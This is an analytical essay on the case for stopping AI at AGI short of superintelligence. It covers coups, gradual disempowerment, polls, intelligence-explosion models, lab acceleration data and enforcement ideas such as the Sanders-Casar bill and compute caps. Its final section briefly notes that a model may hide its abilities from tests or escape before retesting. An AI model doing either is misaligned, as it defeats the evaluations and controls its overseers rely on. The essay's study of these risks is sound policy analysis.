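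AGI would be enough for some kinds of domination. Anyone seizing a country illegally has always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate. If a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing in a way that stops it, the coup has about a 0.004 percent chance of success. If AGI and robots could replace 950 of those people, the chance would rise to about 60 percent. People influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but the need for so many helpers is still an important protection. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but copies of one system would probably all obey or all refuse, and the person planning the coup might control the training.

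Superintelligence would also let whoever controls it dominate people who have AGI of their own. Two countries with similar numbers of AGIs might deter each other, as countries with similar armies do, but a country with the only superintelligence might have no rival to fear. Stopping at AGI would therefore protect people from foreign domination better than from domination by their own governments.

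### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rebellious AI. Companies, governments and cultures mostly serve people today, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need human work and thought to function.

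In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending for about 70 percent. Office workers can afford to buy coffee from a café because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, companies would pay people less and would then have less reason to make what people want.

Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought. It could also use AI to shape their opinions and make it harder for them to organise.

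Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideologies could do only so much damage before the communities that held them collapsed, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

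Controlling each AI would not stop companies from replacing people. Even if every system obeyed the company that ran it, companies that refused to replace people would lose business to those that did. The companies that gained most could then use their wealth to lobby against laws that protect human workers. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

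People might not notice their loss of influence at first, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share of income going to people fell from 100 to 20 percent, they would have twice as much income but would control only a fifth of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic necessities in a very wealthy economy.

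The mass replacement of workers could begin at AGI or even earlier, because it requires only AI that does most jobs well and cheaply enough, without any sudden jump in ability. It is therefore an argument against AGI as well as superintelligence, and someone who finds it convincing should prefer Aguirre's tools to both.

Superintelligence would mainly make the loss harder to reverse. People who had handed their work to AGI could in principle take it back, because they would still be able to understand it. But they might not keep the skills for long. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs that seem likely to go to AI. If a country trained no doctors for 30 years, its youngest doctors would be in their fifties.

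*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This criticism is reasonable, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, restrictive laws, or a collapse in the consumer spending that helps pay for AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important for their government to protect workers.

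Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway's government gets a lot of its revenue from oil and gas, which need few workers, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Countries that protect people's political rights before AI replaces most workers might also stay democratic. But they would have to maintain those protections for generations, against companies and officials who no longer needed the public's cooperation.

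A superintelligence might even help with this, by finding and enforcing an agreement that kept people in charge. But its owners would have to want such an agreement, so the danger of concentrated power would remain.

### Nothing left to do

Some people would dislike living with a superintelligence even if it served everyone equally and nobody abused it. They value inventing and discovering things themselves, and it matters to them that people do this work. An AI that could always do it better would leave them well cared for but only watching. Even so, some of them would welcome superhuman systems that had no goals of their own and only extended human thought, so that people still decided what to attempt.

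Whether AGI would already cause this loss depends on what gives a person purpose. People who mainly want their colleagues or customers to need them could lose that once AGI exists. A scientist in the top few percent of a field could still make discoveries that an AGI at the 90th percentile would miss, though thousands of fast copies would be competing for the easier ones. With a superintelligence, no discovery would require even the best scientists. Some mathematicians experienced a limited version of this in 2026, when AI solved problems they had worked on for years.

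In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In "shallow redundancy", nobody needs to work for a living, but there are still useful things to do, such as raising children, exercising and learning. In "deep redundancy", technology makes even those efforts unnecessary. For example, a pill could keep people fit, and an AI might bring up a child better than the parents could. AGI could bring about shallow redundancy, but deep redundancy would probably require superintelligence.

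Bostrom thinks life could still be very good under deep redundancy. People could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that require their own effort. A golfer could ask a robot to put the ball in the hole, but that would not count as playing golf. Traditions and relationships would provide other purposes. For example, a family might want its own members to cook a holiday meal, no matter how well a machine could cook it.

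Chess supports Bostrom's reply, since it is still popular decades after computers surpassed the best human players. But nobody outside a chess game depends on who wins. A cancer researcher wants patients to live, and if a superintelligence could find the cure first, a rule against asking it would only make the patients wait. Bostrom's reply works well for people who enjoy an activity for itself, but less well for people who want to do something that others need.

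Another reply is that people could choose how much help to accept, as a climber can walk up a mountain that has a cable car. Soares suggested something like this, with a superintelligence setting up guardrails and handing most choices back to people. Such limits are easy to justify when they harm only the people who choose them. But cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If human researchers insisted on solving the problem themselves and took ten years longer than a superintelligence would, up to 100 million more people could die, and few people would accept that to protect researchers' sense of purpose.

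Competition would make some limits hard to keep. A poet can ignore what other poets do with AI, but a company or an army that refused a superintelligence's help might lose to one that accepted it. People could agree on rules, much as sports ban performance-enhancing drugs, but the superintelligence's owners would have to comply. If such agreements are possible, the loss of purpose is a good reason to keep superintelligence out of some parts of life but a weak reason never to build it.

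### What Americans tell pollsters

The poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement on Superintelligence is useful here because it covers AGI and superintelligence separately. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that pollsters interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They asked about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

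Caution about AGI was nearly as common as caution about superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 57 percent thought that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 64 percent thought the same of superhuman AI. The gap was wider for a permanent ban, which 17 percent wanted for expert-level AI and 30 percent wanted for superhuman AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* for the latter figure.

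The descriptions people read first may explain part of the gap. The text on expert-level AI mentioned "significant risks", while the text on superhuman AI mentioned "extreme risks" and added that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

More respondents liked the benefits of AGI than those of superintelligence. Eighty-three percent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 58 percent said the same about "ending disease, aging, and death" with superhuman AI. This fits the claim that human-level AI is enough, although some people may simply not want to end death.

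Only the 30 percent who would never develop superhuman AI seem to object to a controlled one, and some of them may think nobody could control it. Another 34 percent would allow it once it was confirmed to be controllable and safe. Yet 65 percent called concentration of power a good reason not to develop it, almost as many as the 66 percent who said the same of the risk of human extinction. People rated each reason separately, so many may see concentrated power as a serious drawback but not a decisive one.

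Newer polls show how much the results depend on the question:

- For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026.
- In late September, the firm that ran the 2025 poll surveyed 1,000 registered voters, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything.
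- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced, Common Dreams reported.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gives results from a national poll of adults.

| What people had to choose between | Share choosing the restriction | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
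| Agreeing or disagreeing that companies should have to show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | Common Dreams |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Supporting or opposing companies that build superintelligent AI | 58% | Mousicos |
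| Four options for the pace of development, including a stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

Support for the temporary ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Many of them seem to want some protection, and to choose a ban when it is the only protection offered. The 82 percent figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In Quinnipiac's four-way question, another 47 percent wanted to slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

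The question about the Sanders and Casar bill combined two policies, so the 68 percent may include people who care about only one of them. The bill would ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. Someone could support that ban and still want a superintelligence that people could switch off. The 58 percent who opposed superintelligent AI may also have had an uncontrolled system in mind, since 61 percent of voters in the same poll thought people would keep little or no control over it.

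These polls cover only Americans, about 4 percent of the world's population, so they can't show whether most people who would live with a superintelligence would consent to it. They do suggest that control alone would not satisfy everyone. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Proof that a superintelligence would always obey its owners would do little to reassure the larger group.

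## Whether AGI would lead on to superintelligence

Premise 4 of the case for stopping is that people can have AGI without going on to superintelligence. This could be false for a purely technical reason. AI research is mental work, so AGIs could do it. If they improved AI fast enough, superintelligence might arrive before governments or companies had decided whether they wanted it.

Companies would still have to put AGIs to work on AI research and give them chips. But the leading companies already aim to automate this research, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, so nobody would need to make a new decision. Chan and the co-authors, who include Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki, think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success,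 and is the work that AI companies know best.

### The feedback loop

Good's intelligence explosion depends on each machine designing a better one, but this loop needn't speed up. Each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that even a cleverer machine would take longer to find it.

Recent work focuses on software because companies can use an improved program for research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to do AI research could start a runaway loop without additional chips.

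In their model, the outcome depends on a number called *r*. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* is the number of times it doubles when researchers double the total research they have ever done. Suppose AI does all the research and *r* is 2:

1. Doubling total research doubles efficiency twice. A single doubling of efficiency therefore needs total research to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.
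2. The next doubling of efficiency multiplies the total by 1.41 again, so it takes 1.41 times as much new research as the last one did.
3. The software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips do twice as much research each month.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71 times as long as the last.

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency needs four times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has only doubled, so the work takes twice as long. In general, the length of each doubling relative to the last is

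2^(1/*r*) / 2,

which is below 1 when *r* is above 1.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, cite estimates that AI software becomes three to six times as efficient every year, which means a doubling every five to eight months. If the first doubling after full automation takes six months, the model gives these times:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | Time to become a million times as efficient |
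| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | over 500,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Nobody knows how much more efficient software would have to become to turn AGI into superintelligence. If *r* is 2, the amount hardly matters, because the first few doublings take up most of the time. If *r* is 0.8, the transition could take a decade or a lifetime, depending on the amount.

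If *r* stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect real growth of this kind to flatten into an S-shaped curve well before that point, but they say nobody knows when the flattening would begin for AI research.

### How large is *r*?

Ho and Whitfill used historical data on AI progress to estimate *r* in three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. All three imply acceleration, but the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. At the lower end, if the estimate is a few tenths too high, progress would slow down instead. The data also come from years when people did most of the research, and *r* could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

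Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. The result depends heavily on where in the range *r* lies. In the simple model above, the tenfold speed-up takes 1.6 years if *r* is 1.9, by which time software is about 130 times as efficient. If *r* is 1.2, it takes 4.1 years, and software has to become a million times as efficient, which may not be possible.

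Even if *r* is below 1, the wait could be short, because the change from human to AI researchers could itself cause a large one-off jump in speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer will have enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. If automation made research ten times as fast overnight, the first doubling in the model would take 18 days instead of six months. With *r* at 0.8, software would become 1,000 times as efficient in 15 months instead of 12 years, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

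### Limited computing power

AI systems doing research would need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, using the same elasticity *σ* that Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so better thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments. The alternative model, which allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems, gives a *σ* of about zero. In that case, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

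Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the speedup for values in between. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half of AI research, and AI makes the thinking infinitely productive. Research would go 35 percent faster if *σ* is 0.3, twice as fast if it is 0.5, and 16 times as fast if it is 0.8.

Even a *σ* of 1, which does not limit the speed of research, makes an explosion harder to sustain. If research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, doubling the AI workforce raises effort by only 41 percent. Progress then speeds up only if *r* is above 2, which is higher than all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. At 1.9, each doubling would take 2 percent longer than the last, and at 1.2 it would take 26 percent longer.

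But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments doubled whenever efficiency did, *r* would again need only to exceed 1. The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must get bigger as fast as efficiency improves. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases and might learn to do it better.

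### Tasks that AI cannot do

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of it at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster, just as the human overseers Branwen describes limit how much a company can speed up.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it makes AI research cheaper to run, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Lower costs alone would never lift research past the tenfold ceiling, but halving the human share would raise the ceiling to twentyfold. If an AGI can't tell a promising research idea from a poor one, a million more copies of it wouldn't help much with choosing ideas. A modest AGI might therefore speed up research a lot without starting an intelligence explosion.

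Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues say a run can last three months or more. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the third takes three. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, progress would stop accelerating at that point, but software would still become 16 times as efficient each year. Developers might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. Eth and Davidson considered both training times and expensive experiments, and concluded that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway loop.

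A shortage of data could make progress uneven. In mathematics and programming, an AI can make its own attempts and quickly find out which ones succeed, but in biology it may have to wait for experiments. The loop could therefore produce AI that is far beyond people at mathematics and computer security but is not yet superintelligent, because it could take years longer to get far beyond them at medicine or diplomacy.

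### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume very fast, sustained growth without enough evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources that go into it. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but they cite Thorstad when they call such sustained growth a strong assumption.

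*r* measures efficiency, and a large gain in efficiency may bring only a small gain in intelligence. If each noticeable step up in ability needs ten times as much effective computing power as the one before, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would bring three steps. Those steps might take an AI from the level of a competent professional to far beyond any expert, or only to the level of a very good professional.

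Estimates of *r* are an attempt to supply the evidence Thorstad found missing. They answer part of the objection about ideas getting harder to find, since *r* already includes that effect. But they don't address the point about intelligence, and they can't show how long *r* would stay above 1.

### What AI companies have measured

AI's share of the work inside two leading companies rose quickly in 2026. The figures below come from OpenAI, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and, for Anthropic, from Chan and colleagues:

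| Work that AI completed | March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, without help | 23% | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI research tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, without help | 13% | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic's research and development work, with only high-level supervision | 1% | 26% (August) |

These rises are steep, but full automation is still some way off. If the odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete 71 percent of them in May 2027 and 87 percent in December 2027. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. Fortune (2026) reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of these tasks, and that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

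A company's rate of progress is better evidence of a feedback loop than the amount of work its AI does. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's rate of progress. It used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

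*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress is more impressive than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each had supplied half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If thinking and experiments matter equally in improving software, researchers would then have to work nine times as fast.

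Cotra estimates this at four to nine times. The acceleration has also used up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation assumes that METR is right about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

Tom Davidson, who helped develop the *r* model, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic doubled while growth in computing power for training did not speed up. That counts against the view that extra thinking barely helps without extra chips. If AI really is making software improve three times as fast, the speedup has already passed the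 twofold limit that a *σ* of 0.5 would impose in the earlier example. But Davidson thinks chips could still cap research at several times today's pace, and says the outcome "could still go either way".

Google DeepMind's experience seems to have been different. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview the following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

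The two statements can be reconciled. In this interview, recursive self-improvement includes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research alone. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year just to keep progress steady. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort at Google DeepMind without making progress any faster. An *r* below 1 would have a similar effect, but so would a feedback loop still too weak to notice.

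### A sharp change in OpenAI's data

The most dramatic evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its prediction errors as "loss" or a related quantity, perplexity; lower is better for both. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

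AI-driven research could explain why loss has been falling so fast. A LessWrong user gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model that combined the gains from two years of delayed research. It also had spare computing power for the runs that followed. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the fast progress should slow after a few large improvements, because a backlog can't keep loss falling at this rate for years.

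Other measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains that loss also doesn't capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's data therefore show that something important changed in early 2026, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the change.

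### How long AGI might last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the shortest gap between AGI and superintelligence. Its researchers distinguish two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best experts at virtually all tasks and so is close to superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the researchers all expect the first milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of reaching the second before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

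If the models of late 2026 are already close to AGI, this means roughly even odds that much better AI will follow AGI within about a year. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also allowed about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence. In February 2026 real progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, at that pace, the same transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

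The group changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The group estimates that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4 percent. The group was right to update after such a surprise, but it admits it doesn't know why its model was wrong. Because such a large change rests mainly on one heavily redacted assessment, it could be reversed just as quickly.

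Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. On that view, people could spend more than a decade with AI that does most mental work but still needs them for the rest. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel's own forecast falls in between, with superintelligence by 2030.

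These forecasts differ more on feedback than on whether AI will keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better software together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold without an intelligence explosion. So someone who thinks *r* is well below 1 could still expect superintelligence in the 2030s, if more computing power keeps producing more ability.

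A slow route to superintelligence gives people many chances to stop, because companies have to keep choosing to spend more on chips. A feedback loop that runs on existing chips could give them very few. For example, in the earlier version of Bostrom's model, if AGI would let people live to 200, the best choice was to wait 16 years before going on to superintelligence. On the AI Futures Project's timetable, almost all of that wait would have to be a deliberate delay, and people would have about a year to arrange it.

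## Whether governments and companies could stop at AGI

To stop at AGI, governments would need to draw a line between the AI they allow and the AI they forbid, and inspectors would need a way to tell when someone had crossed it. Every country and company would also need a reason to comply, even when it suspected a rival was cheating. The most detailed attempt so far is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

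### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI.

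The two lawmakers published the full text on 23 September. Its main provisions are:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a ban on any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits
- an immediate pause on advanced AI, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules
- federal charters for companies that build or sell advanced AI after the pause, with government approval before each public release
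- a national policy of seeking a worldwide ban, through treaties, work with allies and export controls

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover far more than the newest models.

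People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

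The bill faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder rules, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In November the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had still not become law. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

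Casar told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

### What the bill would do to AGI

In their early September summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under this definition, a ban on superintelligence would also have banned AGI.

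The text they published three weeks later has a higher threshold. According to Stan, it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equalled people would fall outside the first part. But the wording doesn't specify which people a court should compare the AI with, so a judge could rule either way on an AI that beats 92 percent of trained professionals but not the best ones.

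The part about disempowerment depends on power rather than intelligence. A single AGI could hardly overthrow a government, but ten million fast copies might be able to. A court would have to decide whether to count the copies as one system or ten million.

The precursor traits are the part of the bill that matters most for AGI. The bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and its list of traits includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. Any one trait would make a system illegal, even if its developer only used it internally. Almost any AGI could do AI research, so the bill would ban AGI however it defined superintelligence.

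Reason argues that the bill would ban today's models as well. The sponsors said in their press release that current AI "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which the bill also prohibits. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, strengthens Reason's argument. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also forbids automating it. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer who misjudged what any of these terms covers could go to prison.

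Supporters might reply that they want to halt today's frontier AI development anyway, and that the pause would do so openly, but the ban on precursors would continue after the pause ended. The bill as written therefore does not suit anyone who wants to keep AGI and forbid only superintelligence.

Casar's narrower idea comes closer to a stop at AGI. A hospital or a law firm could use an AGI freely, but an AI company could not let it design its own successor. This forbidden use is hard to define. The current bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, so a ban on all AI help would force its programmers to change how they work. A ban on research without human involvement would be easy to evade, because a company could pay someone to approve every change without reading it.

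Even a perfect version would block only the fast route to superintelligence. Companies could still get there more slowly with human researchers and more chips.

### Counting computation

Aguirre would limit computing power instead. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 operations, and its running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Companies would have to report anything above 10^25 operations or 10^18 per second. Roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the reporting threshold for speed, and about 100,000 can reach the cap. When Aguirre proposed these limits in March 2025, nobody had trained a system with 10^27 operations.

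Officials can count computing operations without agreeing on what intelligence is. They would also have few companies to deal with. Only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Google are among the few companies that design them.

Much of the checking and enforcement could be built into the chips. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key, so an inspector could tell which chip had sent a response. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip whose response arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station that sent the request. A chip could also block connections to any others not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Chips could run on a licence that expires after a set number of operations, so a regulator could switch off a model by not renewing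 the licence.

Several governments could share control of these licences. If every renewal needed both American and Chinese approval, either country could shut down the other's data centres, and neither would be likely to accept that. Requiring approval from any two of the United States, China and a neutral body would avoid giving either country a veto. But no such scheme would bind a country that made its own chips without the controls.

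Better software would gradually make the caps useless. Aguirre acknowledges this and cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. The estimates for AI software that Genewein and colleagues cite are higher, at three to six times a year. If a cap of 10^27 is right today, these rates imply the following:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^27 operations achieve what 10^28 do now | Cap needed after five years to hold ability constant |
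| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 1 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1 × 10^23 |

In all three cases the cap would have to fall below what GPT-4 needed. A cap that low would restrict many ordinary businesses and leave the regulator with far more of them to inspect. Cheaper hardware makes this worse. Aguirre cites a historical fall of about 30 percent a year in the cost of a given level of performance. At that rate, a $100 million project would cost $17 million after five years.

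Companies could also get around the caps without better software. They could train a small model on a large one's answers, so the rules would have to count the large model's computation too. They could also run many systems that each stayed just below the speed limit. Suppose one AGI working at human speed needs a single H100. The cap would then allow 100,000 copies in one connected system, and 24 million after five years if software became three times as efficient each year. The approved lists of connections would help keep systems separate, but someone would have to keep lowering the cap.

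Aguirre thinks a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless it is quite low, and would therefore use strict liability and licensing against AGI and keep the caps mainly for superintelligence. This might suit someone who wants to stop at AGI better than it suits Aguirre, since it leaves room for human-level systems. But nobody knows how much computation separates AGI from superintelligence, so a cap could be low enough to forbid the AGI such people want or high enough to permit the superintelligence they want to prevent.

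### Testing for dangerous abilities

A limit on what AI can do, like the precursor list, doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. A small model that can design a pathogen exceeds the limit just as a large one does. Most of the problems with this kind of limit are in the tests used to check what a model can do.

Testers can only examine a system that already exists. Aguirre calls it "a dangerous road" to build systems first and then decide whether they are unsafe, because a company that has spent a fortune on one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others may steal it. This is a bigger problem for superintelligence than for most products, because a system that fails a test for the ability to escape may escape before it can be tested again.

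A low score can also mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. A model may do much better a few months later with better tools, or it may hide what it can do. A developer could also divide a forbidden ability between two systems that each pass the test alone. If a test catches a forbidden ability 90 percent of the time and ten developers each build a system that has it, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65 percent.

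Many dangerous abilities are also useful. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair the software or break into it. A rule against the skill would also take it away from the hospital's defenders, while a rule against misuse would leave it available to criminals.

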